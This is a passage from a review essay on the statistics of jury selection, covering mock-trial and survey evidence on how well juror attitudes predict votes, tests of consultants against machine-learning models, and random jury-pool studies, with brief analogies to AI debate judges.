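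Imperfect prediction also weakens the usual defence of strikes, that they remove the extremes on both sides. Strikes reduce the variance of jurors' leanings (the square of the standard deviation) in proportion to r squared. Six strikes per side from a pool of 24 cut the standard deviation by more than half when predictions are perfect, but by only about 4% when r = 0.3. Moro and Van der Linden's finding that struck juries contain almost no extreme jurors therefore depends on lawyers knowing exactly who the extreme jurors are.

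The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. With perfect knowledge, ten strikes against six give a shift of 0.24 standard deviations for Bermant and Shapard's evenly spread scores, compared with 0.19 for a bell curve. The formula could underestimate the shift for a venire with a few very hostile people who are easy to spot, since striking them would have a larger effect than the overall correlation implies. Trial judges should already have removed many such people for cause.

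### From correlation to accuracy

Studies of jury selection often report how many votes someone predicted correctly instead of a correlation. When votes divide evenly, a simple formula connects the two:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The formula assumes that predictions and leanings both follow bell curves, and that people vote according to whether their leaning is above or below average. A prediction is correct when it falls on the same side of the average as the person's leaning.

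| Correlation r | Share of the variance in leanings explained | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

Someone who explains 9% of the variance therefore predicts 60% of votes correctly, which may sound more impressive but reflects the same skill. The correlation with recorded votes is about a fifth lower than the correlation with leanings, because a vote does not show how strongly the person leaned. The conversion fails when votes divide unevenly. If 80% of jurors vote to convict, anyone can reach 80% accuracy by always predicting a vote to convict, so a consultant's accuracy means little without that base rate.

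### From votes to verdicts

In a case that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations raises each juror's chance of voting for the side it favors from 50% to 57%. Suppose that 11 people vote independently, without discussion, and a simple majority decides. The side then has a 68% chance of getting the six or more votes it needs to win. Personal differences partly cancel in a group, so a small tilt that affects every vote has a larger effect on the result. If the side could freely choose the 11 from 1,000 people, each juror's chance of voting for it would rise to 78% and its chance of winning to about 98%.

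These figures depend on the votes being independent, but people who hear the same evidence do not vote independently, because strong evidence pushes them all the same way. Suppose that, over many cases, half the variation in how people lean comes from the evidence they share and half from differences between them. If strikes raise the average chance that each person votes for a side from 50% to 57%, that side's chance of winning a majority rises only to about 59%. Adding more voters averages out their personal differences but not the effect of the shared evidence, which in many cases has already settled the verdict.

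Actual juries also deliberate, and usually have to be unanimous. Bermant and Shapard describe a curve that relates a jury's first ballot to its verdict, based on earlier work by Kalven and Zeisel. With four guilty votes out of twelve, the chance of a guilty verdict is roughly 10%. With eight it is about 80%, and with nine about 90%. Between four and eight votes, each additional guilty vote therefore raises the chance by about 17 percentage points, while votes near either end change it much less. Raising each juror's chance of voting a given way from 50% to 57% adds 0.84 of a vote to the first ballot. That would change the chance of the verdict by perhaps 15 points in an evenly divided case, but by very little in a case where ten jurors already agree. These figures are rough because part of the curve is a freehand extrapolation.

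The standard model's rule for verdicts fits real juries poorly. If jurors voted independently and all had to agree, twelve people who were each 90% likely to vote guilty would convict only 28% of the time. Roth and colleagues acknowledged that independence probably holds only for the first ballot, before discussion. Salam (2026) points out in *Bias and Accuracy in Jury Selection* that people who deliberate can reach decisions they would not have reached alone, and that lawyers take this into account when choosing jurors. Under a unanimity rule, one determined holdout can prevent a conviction, so a prosecutor who can identify that person may gain more by striking them than the change in the jury's average leaning would suggest.

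## Mock trials and surveys: how well jurors' traits and attitudes predict their votes

How much a side gains from its strikes depends on r, the correlation between its predictions and jurors' true leanings. Most estimates of r come from mock trials and surveys, where researchers can ask people almost anything and then record how each person votes.

As in a consultant's survey, researchers ask people about their backgrounds and opinions and record their verdicts on the same case. They then fit a regression, a formula that weights each answer so that the total comes as close as possible to people's verdicts. This gives the share of the variance in verdicts that the answers explain, and the square root of that share is r.

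In a study reported in 1980, the psychologist Steven Penrod played recordings of four simulated trials to 367 actual jurors. Three were criminal trials for murder, rape and robbery, and the fourth was a civil suit against a transport company over an accident. The recordings averaged 25 minutes and included witnesses, lawyers' speeches and a trial judge's instructions. Jurors' traits and attitudes explained between 5% and 16% of the variance in their verdicts, depending on the case. This is a correlation (r) of 0.22 to 0.40, enough to predict 57% to 63% of votes correctly when votes divide evenly. If the study recorded only which side each juror voted for, the correlation with jurors' underlying leanings was about a quarter higher, and the accuracy 59% to 67%.

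Penrod concluded that survey-based selection was ineffective and no threat to impartial juries. Calling it ineffective is a little strong. If one side strikes ten of 28 candidates and the other strikes none, an r between 0.22 and 0.40 shifts the jury's average leaning by 0.13 to 0.23 standard deviations. That effect is small but might be worth paying for in a large lawsuit.

Penrod's study does not support Cleary's argument that if jury selection accounts for 5% to 15% of the variability in verdicts, other aspects of the trial must account for the remaining 85% to 95%. Everyone who judged a given case in the study heard the same recording, so differences in the evidence cannot explain why some voted guilty and others did not. The unexplained variation comes from chance and from differences among jurors that Penrod did not measure. Better questions might therefore improve the predictions.

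### Background traits and general attitudes

Hepburn (1980), in *The Objective Reality of Evidence and the Utility of Systematic Jury Selection*, reported how well background traits and attitudes each predicted verdicts. Interviewers visited 305 registered voters in St. Louis County, Missouri, and gave each a six-page summary based on a real murder trial. The defence argued that police officers, upset by a colleague's death, had falsified evidence against the defendant, a young Black man.

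Nine background traits, including age, sex, race, education and military service, together explained 8% of the variance in verdicts. Only age and military service were individually linked to the verdict at a statistically significant level, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.18. A lawyer who struck people by race would have gained almost nothing, because the correlation between race and the verdict was only 0.08 in absolute value.

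Two short attitude scales predicted verdicts better. One had four questions about trust in the police, such as whether officers would plant evidence on someone accused of killing an officer. The other had five questions about punishment and the rights of the accused. Each scale correlated at about 0.3 with the verdict, and Hepburn's published correlations imply that the two together explain about 15% of the variance in verdicts.

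Consultants often use traits as stand-ins for attitudes they cannot ask about in court. Hepburn's data suggest that this loses most of the information. The nine traits had a combined correlation of 0.39 with attitudes to punishment, and those attitudes had a correlation of 0.29 with the verdict. If the traits affected the verdict only through those attitudes, their correlation with it would be 0.39 × 0.29, or about 0.11, which would explain about 1% of the variance in verdicts.

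Explaining even the full 8% of the variance in verdicts would improve only slightly on guessing. Of the people who reached a verdict in Hepburn's survey, 57% voted not guilty, so guessing "not guilty" for everyone would be right 57% of the time. If we assume bell curves, the corresponding correlation of 0.28 would raise accuracy to about 61%.

Psychologists have since built questionnaires meant to work in any criminal case. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) reviews two of them. Nine of the Juror Bias Scale's 17 items measure how readily someone assumes that accused people are guilty, and the other eight measure how certain that person would have to be before convicting. Lecci and Myers found that the scale explained 11.6% of the variance in mock jurors' verdicts before they deliberated. Their own Pre-Trial Juror Attitude Questionnaire,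 which covers six attitudes, explained 21%. The two attitudes that best predicted verdicts were a general readiness to convict (a correlation of 0.39) and confidence in the legal system (0.34).

Curley and colleagues also describe work by Lundrigan and colleagues, who tried the newer questionnaire on other people and found that it explained 18.2% of the variation. Adding the Juror Bias Scale and a third questionnaire, on attitudes to legal authority, raised this only to 21.2%. They also found that such attitudes matter partly because people who are prone to convict accept a lower standard of proof.

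| What researchers measured | Source | Variance explained | r | Votes predicted correctly in an evenly divided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine background traits | Hepburn | 8% | 0.28 | 59% |
| Attitudes to police and punishment | Calculated from Hepburn | 15% | 0.38 | 62% |
| Traits and attitudes, four trials | Penrod | 5–16% | 0.22–0.40 | 57–63% |
| Juror Bias Scale | Curley and colleagues | 11.6% | 0.34 | 61% |
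| Pre-Trial Juror Attitude Questionnaire | Curley and colleagues | 21% | 0.46 | 65% |
| The same, plus two other scales | Curley and colleagues | 21.2% | 0.46 | 65% |

The cases and samples differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. None of these measures gets far beyond 65%, but attitudes do predict votes better than background. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, is consistent with this. It lists the jury's mix of attitudes and of authoritarian personalities among the factors with consistent effects on verdicts. The only demographic factor on that list is the jury's similarity to the defendant.

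Cleary notes that jurors are often lenient towards a defendant who resembles them but sometimes hold such a defendant to a higher standard.

### Attitudes to the issues in the case

General questionnaires leave out whatever is specific to a case. In *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of questions matters. They recruited 2,041 people online for three experiments, each with a different civil case: an insurer accused of handling a claim in bad faith, a wrongful birth suit, and a doctor accused of a negligent misdiagnosis. Some participants answered no voir dire questions, some answered a minimal set about their previous legal experience and whether they thought they were biased, and others answered an extended set about civil lawsuits, the kinds of parties involved and the relevant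 law.

Most of the extended questions predicted both verdicts and damages, while demographic information and the minimal questions predicted neither. In many federal trials, the judge asks all the questions and finishes within half an hour. If those questions resemble the minimal set, a lawyer's r may be close to zero, and even a consultant who knows exactly which attitudes matter cannot find out which jurors hold them.

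The size of the positive result is harder to estimate, because a statistically significant predictor of a verdict can still be a weak one. The three experiments had between 651 and 713 participants each. If about a third of each experiment's participants answered the extended questions, a correlation of roughly 0.13 between an answer and the verdict would have been statistically significant, but it would explain less than 2% of the variance in verdicts. Five such questions, if their answers were unrelated to each other, would together explain about 8%, as much as Hepburn's nine background traits.

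Questions about racial prejudice can help predict verdicts in some trials but not in others. In the study of the Pre-Trial Juror Attitude Questionnaire, the racial-bias items had a correlation of only 0.06 with verdicts, but race was not prominent in the mock crime. Holland & Hart's *Can You Reliably Ask Jurors Not to Be Biased?*, a law firm's article, cites an experiment in which more prejudiced mock jurors gave less favourable verdicts to Black plaintiffs but not to white ones.

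According to Cleary, Penrod found only weak links between jurors' verdicts in robbery, murder, rape and negligence trials. Someone who votes against one defendant is only slightly more likely than others to vote against the next. This supports the consultants' practice of running a new survey for each case and explains why the search for a generally pro-prosecution juror has yielded so little.

Attitudes may also influence a jury through deliberation, an effect that regressions on jurors' first votes miss. Yamamoto and Maeder (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, asked 83 Canadians about punishment and the insanity defence, then brought them together a few days later to read a fictional murder case and deliberate for up to 45 minutes. Those who generally favoured punishment made fewer remarks supporting the defence. Such a juror might lose the defence someone else's vote as well as their own.

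### Does the evidence matter more than the juror?

Critics of scientific jury selection reply that evidence decides trials and attitudes matter little. Hepburn cites a study of former jurors by Saks, Werner and Ostrom in which the strength of the evidence had more than seven times as much influence on verdicts as attitudes did. That ratio depends on how widely the researchers varied the evidence. And because everyone in a courtroom hears the same evidence, its strength can't help a lawyer decide which of two people to strike.

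Hepburn tried to settle the matter by asking people to rate each piece of evidence in the summary after they had given their verdicts. Once he took those ratings into account, the verdict's correlation with trust in the police fell from 0.30 to 0.15, and its correlation with attitudes to punishment fell from 0.29 to 0.12. His published correlations imply that the ratings alone explain about 52% of the variance in verdicts, and that adding both attitudes raises this by only about two percentage points.

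All 305 people had read the same six pages, so the differences in their ratings came from differences among the people, not in the evidence. People who trusted the police rated the prosecution's evidence as stronger, with a correlation of 0.32, which suggests that attitudes worked partly by affecting how people saw the evidence. Some may also have adjusted their ratings to justify the verdict they had just given. A lawyer doesn't have these ratings before a trial, so the relevant figure is the 15% that attitudes explain without them.

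*Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (Phalen, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the three civil experiments and found a similar pattern. Participants who felt more negative about the defendant were more inclined to accept the plaintiff's evidence, even on points unrelated to the defendant's behaviour, and less inclined to accept the defence's. They also found the defendant liable more often. The researchers measured these feelings after participants had read the case, so the evidence may have shaped the feelings too.

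A more moderate claim is that jurors' traits matter mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. In 1966 Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who ran the first large study of American juries, suggested that doubt about the facts frees jurors to follow their sentiments, an idea now called the liberation hypothesis. Curley and colleagues report that De La Fuente and colleagues found that jurors' existing biases affected their judgments when the evidence was ambiguous but not when it favoured the prosecution. Ingriselli (2015) cites a 1979 experiment by Ugwuegbu in which white jurors rated Black defendants as more culpable than white ones when the evidence was ambiguous.

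Other results support the hypothesis less clearly. In a 1968 study by Boehm, which Hepburn describes, 62% of verdicts followed the evidence regardless of how authoritarian the juror was. But the least authoritarian jurors were more lenient than the most authoritarian even when the evidence was strong. *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions* (Reskin and Visher, 1986) judged that earlier direct tests of the hypothesis had given "mixed and nonpersuasive results".

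Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose an attitude has a correlation of 0.3 with jurors' leanings, and compare people one standard deviation above and below the average on it:

| Share of all jurors who would convict | Convict, high scorers | Convict, low scorers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 38% | 25 points |
| 95% | 98% | 92% | 6 points |

The attitude shifts jurors' leanings by the same amount whether the evidence is strong or ambiguous. But when the evidence is strong, few jurors are close enough to the line between verdicts for the shift to change their vote. Experiments that record only votes cannot distinguish this explanation from the bolder claim that ambiguity lets people interpret the evidence as they prefer.

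Carlson and Russo found that mock jurors, both students and people called for jury duty, began to favour one verdict before they had heard all the evidence, and then interpreted new evidence to fit it. If an attitude determines which side a juror favours early on, its effect could grow as the trial proceeds, especially when the evidence is ambiguous.

Both explanations imply that a lawyer's choice of whom to strike matters most in close cases. Researchers disagree about how many trials are close. Curley and colleagues argue that ambiguity is normal at trial, because defendants facing strong evidence tend to confess and weak cases seldom reach court. Kalven and Zeisel found that trial judges agreed with the jury's verdict in 78% of trials, which suggests that most cases are clear, but two people who each convicted at random 80% of the time would agree in 68% of cases. In an AI debate over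 a question of value, which no fact can settle, the debate judges' own attitudes could probably affect the decision at least as much as jurors' attitudes can in a close trial.

### From the mock trial to the courtroom

Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, concluded that, after three decades of research, the method may have some value but flaws in the studies prevent a clear answer. Some of those flaws make prediction look more accurate than it would be in court.

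Researchers usually test a regression on the same people they used to build it, so the weights fit accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. With 367 jurors, 20 traits unrelated to the verdict would still explain about 5% of the variance on average, as much as Penrod's models explained in his least predictable case. The standard correction for this reduces Hepburn's 8% to about 5%, and accuracy in his survey from 61% to about 59%, against a base rate of 57%. A consultant who applies the same weights to a new venire should expect to do slightly worse still. The newer attitude questionnaire seems to hold up better, since it explained nearly as much in Lundrigan and colleagues' sample as in the original one.

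Thin case materials probably also exaggerate the influence of jurors' traits and attitudes, because jurors in a trial that lasts weeks have far more evidence to consider than people who read a few pages. Devine and colleagues reviewed 206 studies, of which 136 used mock juries, and before 1985 most researchers gave their mock jurors written materials instead of a recording. *Growth and Maturation in Psychology and Law* describes an experiment by Baumeister and Darley in which a defendant's good looks affected the recommended sentence when the researchers left out details of the offence, but not when they included them.

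Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison, and it is unclear whether this makes attitudes look more or less predictive than they are in real trials. Real jurors may try harder to put their opinions aside, which would weaken the link between attitudes and votes. But mock jurors, with nothing at stake, may answer carelessly, which would make their votes harder to predict. In the three civil experiments, the researchers dropped 526 of the 2,567 people they recruited, most of them for failing attention checks, whereas a court has to count the votes of inattentive jurors too.

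Many mock trials stop before deliberation, and discussion makes individual votes harder to predict. The Juror Bias Scale explained 11.6% of the variance in mock jurors' votes before deliberation and 6.1% afterwards. For the newer questionnaire, the figure fell from 21% to 15.1%. These drops matter less for the verdict, because a lawyer most needs to predict how jurors will vote as deliberation begins. In Kalven and Zeisel's interviews with jurors from 225 trials, the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time.

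Surveys also include people with plainly fixed views, whose votes are the easiest to predict. A trial judge would dismiss them for cause. The people left in the jury pool have more similar attitudes, so the same questions will predict their votes less well.

These studies may differ most from real jury selection in how frankly people answer. Hepburn's respondents spoke to an interviewer at home and the civil experiments ran online, whereas prospective jurors often answer aloud in front of a judge, both sides' lawyers and a room of strangers. The Jury Expert's *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (2014) argues that this setting pushes people towards the answers a responsible citizen would give. Another article from The Jury Expert reports that many jurors withheld information during group questioning to appear qualified. Judge Mize's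 private interviews likewise suggest that jurors who stay silent in open court often have something relevant to disclose.

Jurors' attitudes can still affect their verdicts after they say they can be fair. In the civil experiments, some participants watched a video of a trial judge asking whether they could put aside any bias and apply the law, a step lawyers call rehabilitation. Only 11 people answered no, and the researchers excluded them. Salerno and colleagues found that participants described themselves as less biased after rehabilitation, but their attitudes affected their verdicts just as much as before.

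No one knows how much this lack of candour reduces accuracy, but a hypothetical example gives an idea. Suppose that people's answers in court correlate at 0.7 with the answers they would give in private, and reveal nothing else about how they will vote. An attitude measure with an r of 0.40 in a survey would then have an r of 0.28 in court, and its accuracy in an evenly divided case would fall from 63% to 59%.

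## Controlled tests of lawyers, consultants and algorithms

The correlations from mock trials measure how well a regression can predict votes from jurors' answers. A lawyer or consultant who reads the same answers may predict them better or worse. Testing this requires comparing the expert's predictions with actual votes, which is hard in court because the people a lawyer strikes don't vote.

### Letting the struck jurors vote

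Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond, who had studied the Mitchell-Stans jury, published an experiment in 1978 that used twelve federal criminal trials. People whom the lawyers had struck, and others whom the court had not needed, formed shadow juries, which followed the real trials and reached verdicts that did not count. The experiment therefore showed how different people decided the same trial, which lists of consultants' wins do not show.

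Kostyshak and Sukhatme report that the strikes appear to have changed at least one of the twelve verdicts. One in twelve is 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from under 1% to 38%. Twelve trials are also too few to detect the gain the theory predicts. If the defence has ten strikes, the prosecution has six and both predict jurors' leanings with a correlation of 0.3, the chance of an acquittal in an evenly divided case rises by only about five percentage points.

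A different verdict from a shadow jury is weak proof of the lawyers' skill, because two juries drawn at random will sometimes disagree about the same evidence, and because shadow jurors, like mock jurors, have nothing at stake. Later researchers have cited the experiment as a sign that lawyers sometimes strike people who might have favoured their own side.

### What lawyers look for

Laboratory studies are less realistic but let researchers control what lawyers see. Penrod (1980), in *Practicing Attorneys' Jury Selection Strategies*, recruited 19 Boston lawyers who had tried an average of 96 jury cases each. The lawyers saw juror profiles, each with a photograph and details such as age, occupation, politics and whether the person thought many defendants escape conviction on technicalities. After reading a transcript from a murder or rape case, each lawyer rated the jurors' likely bias on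 a seven-point scale.

The profiles varied in eleven characteristics, but the lawyers tended to rely on only one or two. They partly agreed about which characteristics indicated bias. When asked beforehand what they looked for in jurors, they mentioned intelligence most often, but they best remembered the occupations of the people they had just assessed. Ratings like these show how lawyers judge people but don't measure how often they are right.

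Race can strongly influence such judgments. Diamond and Hans describe an experiment in which Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked practising lawyers and students to act as the prosecutor of a Black man accused of robbery and assault. Participants had to strike one of two prospective jurors, a journalist who had written about police misconduct or a business executive who was sceptical of forensic evidence. When photographs showed the journalist as Black and the executive as white, the practising lawyers struck the journalist 79% of the time. When the races were swapped, they struck the journalist 43% of the time. Participants rarely gave race as their reason and instead cited the person's background or attitudes. In Hepburn's survey, which also concerned a Black defendant, race had almost no correlation with the verdict.

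Lawyers and trial judges also pay attention to how confident a prospective juror sounds. Mary Rose and Diamond gave them scenarios in which one person said "I would be fair" and another said "I'm pretty sure I could be fair". Trial judges were less inclined to remove the person who gave the more certain answer, as lawyers expected. But people can be both confident and biased. Before the trial of John Walker Lindh, an American whom US forces had captured in Afghanistan, three-quarters of the people in a public survey said they could be impartial jurors. One of them promised to be "more than fair" and also said that Lindh "is guilty of something".

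### Whether they strike the right people

Kerr, Kramer and colleagues (1991), in *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases*, compared professionals' choices with mock jurors' verdicts. Some of the mock jurors had seen prejudicial news coverage of the case. Experienced prosecutors, defence lawyers and trial judges then indicated whom they would challenge. The jurors they challenged were as biased as those they kept. After all the challenges, both for cause and peremptory, the remaining jurors' verdicts still differed from those of jurors who had not seen the coverage. Prosecutors nevertheless removed a disproportionate number of Black mock jurors.

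Asking people about the coverage didn't help either. Those who admitted they might find it hard to disregard were no more likely to convict than those who didn't. Publicity is a difficult test for lawyers, though, because if it shifts everyone in the same direction by the same amount, no choice among the people who saw it can undo the effect. The professionals' failure to identify the most biased people in the group is stronger evidence against them.

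A later experiment suggests one reason. The researcher gave some mock jurors a motive to serve and others a motive to avoid serving, then filmed them answering questions. Lawyers and trial judges who watched the films rated the reluctant jurors as more biased and removed more of them. Mock jurors were better at getting themselves on or off the jury when the mock judge had stressed impartiality, as trial judges normally do, than when the judge had asked for honesty. So the professionals were partly responding to what the jurors wanted them to think. This did not always mislead them, since the reluctant jurors did vote guilty more often.

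One study of real voir dire was more favourable. For *Felony Voir Dire*, Johnson and Haney (1994) observed jury selection in four trials in Santa Cruz County, California, surveyed prospective jurors, and interviewed 29 people whom the court had excused and 15 whom it had kept. They concluded that voir dire removed people with a general bias against either side and made the juries more homogeneous. The trial judges' dismissals for cause may explain some of this effect. Because the excused people never decided the cases, nobody knows how their general bias would have affected their votes.

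Finkelstein and Levin (1997), in *Clear Choices and Guesswork in Peremptory Challenges in Federal Criminal Trials*, used records of real strikes to estimate how much lawyers would agree on whom to strike. Their mathematical model divides strikes into clear choices, which every lawyer would make, and guesses, which are essentially random. They found that only a small proportion were clear choices.

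A few clear choices can still be useful. Suppose a lawyer with six strikes and 24 candidates correctly strikes the most hostile person and uses the other five strikes at random. If the other side does nothing, this shifts the average leaning of those who remain by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of what six perfect strikes would achieve. But lawyers might agree on whom to strike only because they share a mistaken stereotype, and a lawyer with unusual insight would make choices that others would not.

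### When statistics help

An experiment at the University of Toledo, published in 1980, tested whether scientific jury selection improves on such guesses. The researchers trained 48 law students either in lawyers' conventional methods or in using statistical relationships between people's traits and their verdicts. Each student then acted as defence lawyer in one of four criminal cases, questioning prospective jurors and trying to choose those most likely to acquit. The 69 people who served as jurors later heard a recording of the case and gave individual verdicts.

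Overall, the statistical method did no better than the conventional one. It did better in cases where the relationships were strong and worse where they were weak or absent, perhaps because students who had learned to rely on the statistics paid less attention to anything else. With two methods and four cases, an even split would have put only six students in each combination, so the differences between cases are uncertain. But the pattern is plausible, because a statistical rule predicts better when the relationships it uses are stronger.

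Hastie (1991), in *Is Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire an Effective Procedure*, reviewed the evidence and found that lawyers disagreed substantially about which information to use and which jurors to choose. Their predictions were consistently poor. Statistical models were only slightly more accurate, and any useful predictors they found were usually obvious facts about a person's background.

### Three consultants against two algorithms

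In January 2026, Ashwin Murthy and colleagues reported a much larger gap in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*. They recruited mock jurors online and asked about their backgrounds, their experiences and their opinions on workplace fairness, discrimination and corporate responsibility. The mock jurors then read a summary of a wrongful-termination case and chose the plaintiff, the defence or neither. The researchers dropped everyone who chose neither. This apparently left 410 people, since they built their models on 273 and tested them on 137.

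Three professional jury consultants read the case materials and the questionnaires, without seeing the verdicts or each other's answers. They classified each person as leaning towards the plaintiff or the defence, and the researchers took the majority view. The two algorithms used 29 coded features for each person. One, a random forest, builds many decision trees, each from a different random sample of people. Each tree sorts people by their answers until it reaches a prediction, and the forest predicts the verdict that most of the trees predict. The other, nearest neighbours, finds the people in the training group whose answers most resemble the new person's and predicts the verdict that most of them gave.

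The consultants were right about 69.3% of the 137 people, nearest neighbours about 79.6% and the random forest about 81.8%. The researchers did not report the base rate, which we need to interpret these figures, but it follows from two others that they did report. The consultants' recall was 0.756, meaning that they identified 75.6% of the people who favoured the plaintiff. Their precision was 0.720, meaning that 72% of the people they classified as favouring the plaintiff did so.

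Always guessing "plaintiff" would have been right for 78 of the 137 people, or 57%. The number who favoured the plaintiff, P, can be calculated from the consultants' results. The consultants correctly identified 0.756 × P of these people and missed the other 0.244 × P. Since the correct identifications were 72% of everyone they put on the plaintiff's side, they wrongly put another 0.294 × P there. Their errors therefore came to 0.538 × P. Their accuracy of 69.3% means 42 errors, so P is 78. The algorithms' figures give the same answer.

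| Method | Plaintiff voters identified (of 78) | Defence voters identified (of 59) | Accuracy | Gain over base rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "plaintiff" | 78 | 0 | 56.9% | 0 |
| Consultants' majority vote | 59 | 36 | 69.3% | 12 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69 | 40 | 79.6% | 23 |
| Random forest | 67 | 45 | 81.8% | 25 |

The consultants had real skill in this test, since a gain as large as theirs would arise by luck only about 3% of the time. The random forest's gain over the base rate was twice as large, and its lead over the consultants is also unlikely to be luck, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 20 percentage points. The forest was right about 21 of the 42 people the consultants got wrong, and it made only four errors that the consultants avoided.

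For a lawyer with six strikes, the difference is smaller. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer strikes six people at random from those the consultants classified as leaning towards the defence. On average, 3.9 of them would be defence voters, compared with 2.6 if the lawyer chose at random from the whole group and 4.8 if the lawyer used the forest's list. A real lawyer would start with the worst prospects, but the published results do not show how well either method ranks people within its list.

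Attitudes accounted for nearly all of the forest's success. Adding demographic information to the attitude questions left the accuracy of both algorithms unchanged. Murthy and colleagues also measured how much each item helped the forest separate the two groups. Fourteen items, all of them opinion questions, accounted for 99% of the total. The researchers label one of these as demographic, but it is about whether employers should consider race in hiring and promotion.

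Background may still be useful on its own. If opinions about diversity programmes differ by race, for example, a model that includes those opinions already has much of the information that race would add. For the same reason, the researchers point out, leaving race and sex out of a model does not guarantee that it treats groups equally.

### How equal the contest was

The algorithms appear to have had more information than the consultants, although Murthy and colleagues say that the algorithms won "under identical informational constraints". Both sides knew the same things about the 137 people in the test, but the algorithms also had the answers and verdicts of 273 other people who had judged the same case. Nothing in the published account suggests that the consultants had these. They had to work out from experience how an opinion about, say, lawsuits for money would affect a vote in this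 case, whereas the algorithms could estimate the effect from the data.

Training on 273 verdicts from the same case gave the algorithms a large advantage. Neither could have made any prediction without those verdicts, and the researchers found that accuracy kept rising as they added training data. Consultants would normally have survey or mock-trial data on the case, so the experiment tested them without one of their main tools. A more even test would give the consultants the 273 questionnaires and verdicts too, or train the algorithms on one case and test them on another. The algorithms might do much worse in a new case, because Penrod found only weak links between jurors' verdicts in different trials.

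The result is still relevant to real lawsuits, because a wealthy client could pay a few hundred people to read a case summary and give a verdict, then train a model on their answers. The experiment suggests that such a model would predict better than consultants working from experience alone. It is unknown whether the model would beat consultants who had studied the same data.

Everyone in this experiment was probably also easier to predict than a typical juror. By the conversion given earlier, 69% accuracy corresponds to an r of about 0.57 and 82% to about 0.84. In earlier mock trials, the best regressions on attitude questionnaires reached only about 0.46, or 65%. Three consultants with no data on the case are unlikely to have beaten all of those regressions through skill alone.

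One likely cause of the 82% accuracy is that people who chose neither side were dropped. They were presumably close to the line between verdicts, where prediction is hardest, and a court cannot leave such people out. Suppose a questionnaire predicts 65% of votes in a full group. Its accuracy rises to about 68% if the fifth of people closest to the line are dropped, and to about 71% if the closest third are. The published account does not give the number who chose neither side, but dropping them could hardly produce 82% on its own.

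The questions probably also helped. One asked people which side in an employment discrimination case would have a harder time convincing them, which is close to asking for their verdict. Someone who answered such a question frankly in court might face a challenge for cause, and others would be more guarded. The experiment also used a single case, presented in a short written summary, with no deliberation.

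Even if both correlations held in court, the gain would be limited. If each side had six strikes among 24 people, and one side used the forest while the other used the consultants, the side with the forest would shift the jury's average leaning in its favor by roughly 0.1 standard deviations. In an evenly divided case, that would raise each juror's chance of voting its way by four or five percentage points.

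### Why statistical rules combine weak clues better

Research on expert judgment, in hiring for example, has often found that a statistical rule predicts better than a trained person, partly because a rule can combine many weak clues. Suppose ten answers each have a correlation of 0.15 with a juror's leaning and are uncorrelated with one another. A rule that weights all ten equally has a correlation of 0.47 with the leaning and predicts 66% of votes in an evenly divided case. Someone who relies on only two of them, as Penrod's lawyers tended to, has a correlation of 0.21 and predicts 57%.

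Murthy and colleagues tested their algorithms with fewer questions and found the same kind of loss. They repeatedly trained each one on a random selection of the attitude questions:

| Attitude questions used | Random forest, average accuracy | Nearest neighbours, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| 12 | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| 15 | 80.2% | 79.6% |

When limited to eight questions, the forest was on average only two points more accurate than the consultants, who had the whole questionnaire. Most of its lead therefore depended on combining answers to many questions. The researchers did not test a simple formula that adds up the answers, so it is unclear whether the forest's more complicated rules were necessary.

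A rule also gives the same answers the same weight every time. People are less consistent, especially when they are tired or have just met someone memorable. If an expert rates the same jurors twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.7, that inconsistency alone reduces the expert's r by about 16%. In the example with ten clues, it would lower accuracy from 66% to 63%, even for an expert who weighted every clue correctly on average.

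Murthy and colleagues suggest that inconsistency of this kind helps to explain the consultants' lower score. But the three consultants agreed with one another fairly closely, with a reported kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure holds for the people in the test, all three gave the same answer for about 113 of the 137 and split on the other 24. Then at least 18 of their 42 errors, and probably most of them, were unanimous. Three people whose judgments varied at random would rarely make the same mistakes. The consultants more likely shared some wrong assumptions about which opinions mattered in this case, and the 273 verdicts might have corrected those assumptions.

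Trial lawyers have few chances to correct such assumptions. They see the jury's verdict, often without learning how each juror first voted, and they never learn how the people they struck would have voted. A lawyer who always strikes engineers gets no evidence about whether engineers are hostile. Experience alone may therefore make lawyers more confident without making them more accurate. An AI debater that saw every decision a debate judge had made would be in a better position, closer to that of the algorithms, which had 273 known verdicts.

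## Court records: how far verdicts depend on which jurors are drawn

Choosing jurors helps a side only if different people would decide the same case differently. Mock trials suggest they would, but mock jurors have nothing at stake. Since about 2010, economists have used court records to measure how much real juries' verdicts depend on who happens to be called.

### Why random jury pools allow a fair comparison

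Researchers learn little about how jurors affect verdicts by comparing juries that convicted with juries that acquitted, because lawyers helped choose both. A good defence lawyer may seat more sympathetic jurors and also argue the case better. Sympathetic juries would then acquit more often even if their sympathies had no effect on the verdict.

The jury pool avoids this problem. In the Florida counties that most of these studies use, the court randomly assigns people to each trial's pool before the lawyers strike anyone. If, over enough trials, defendants with older pools lose more often than those with younger pools, the difference must come from the people in the pools, because neither the lawyers nor the evidence influenced which pool each defendant got.

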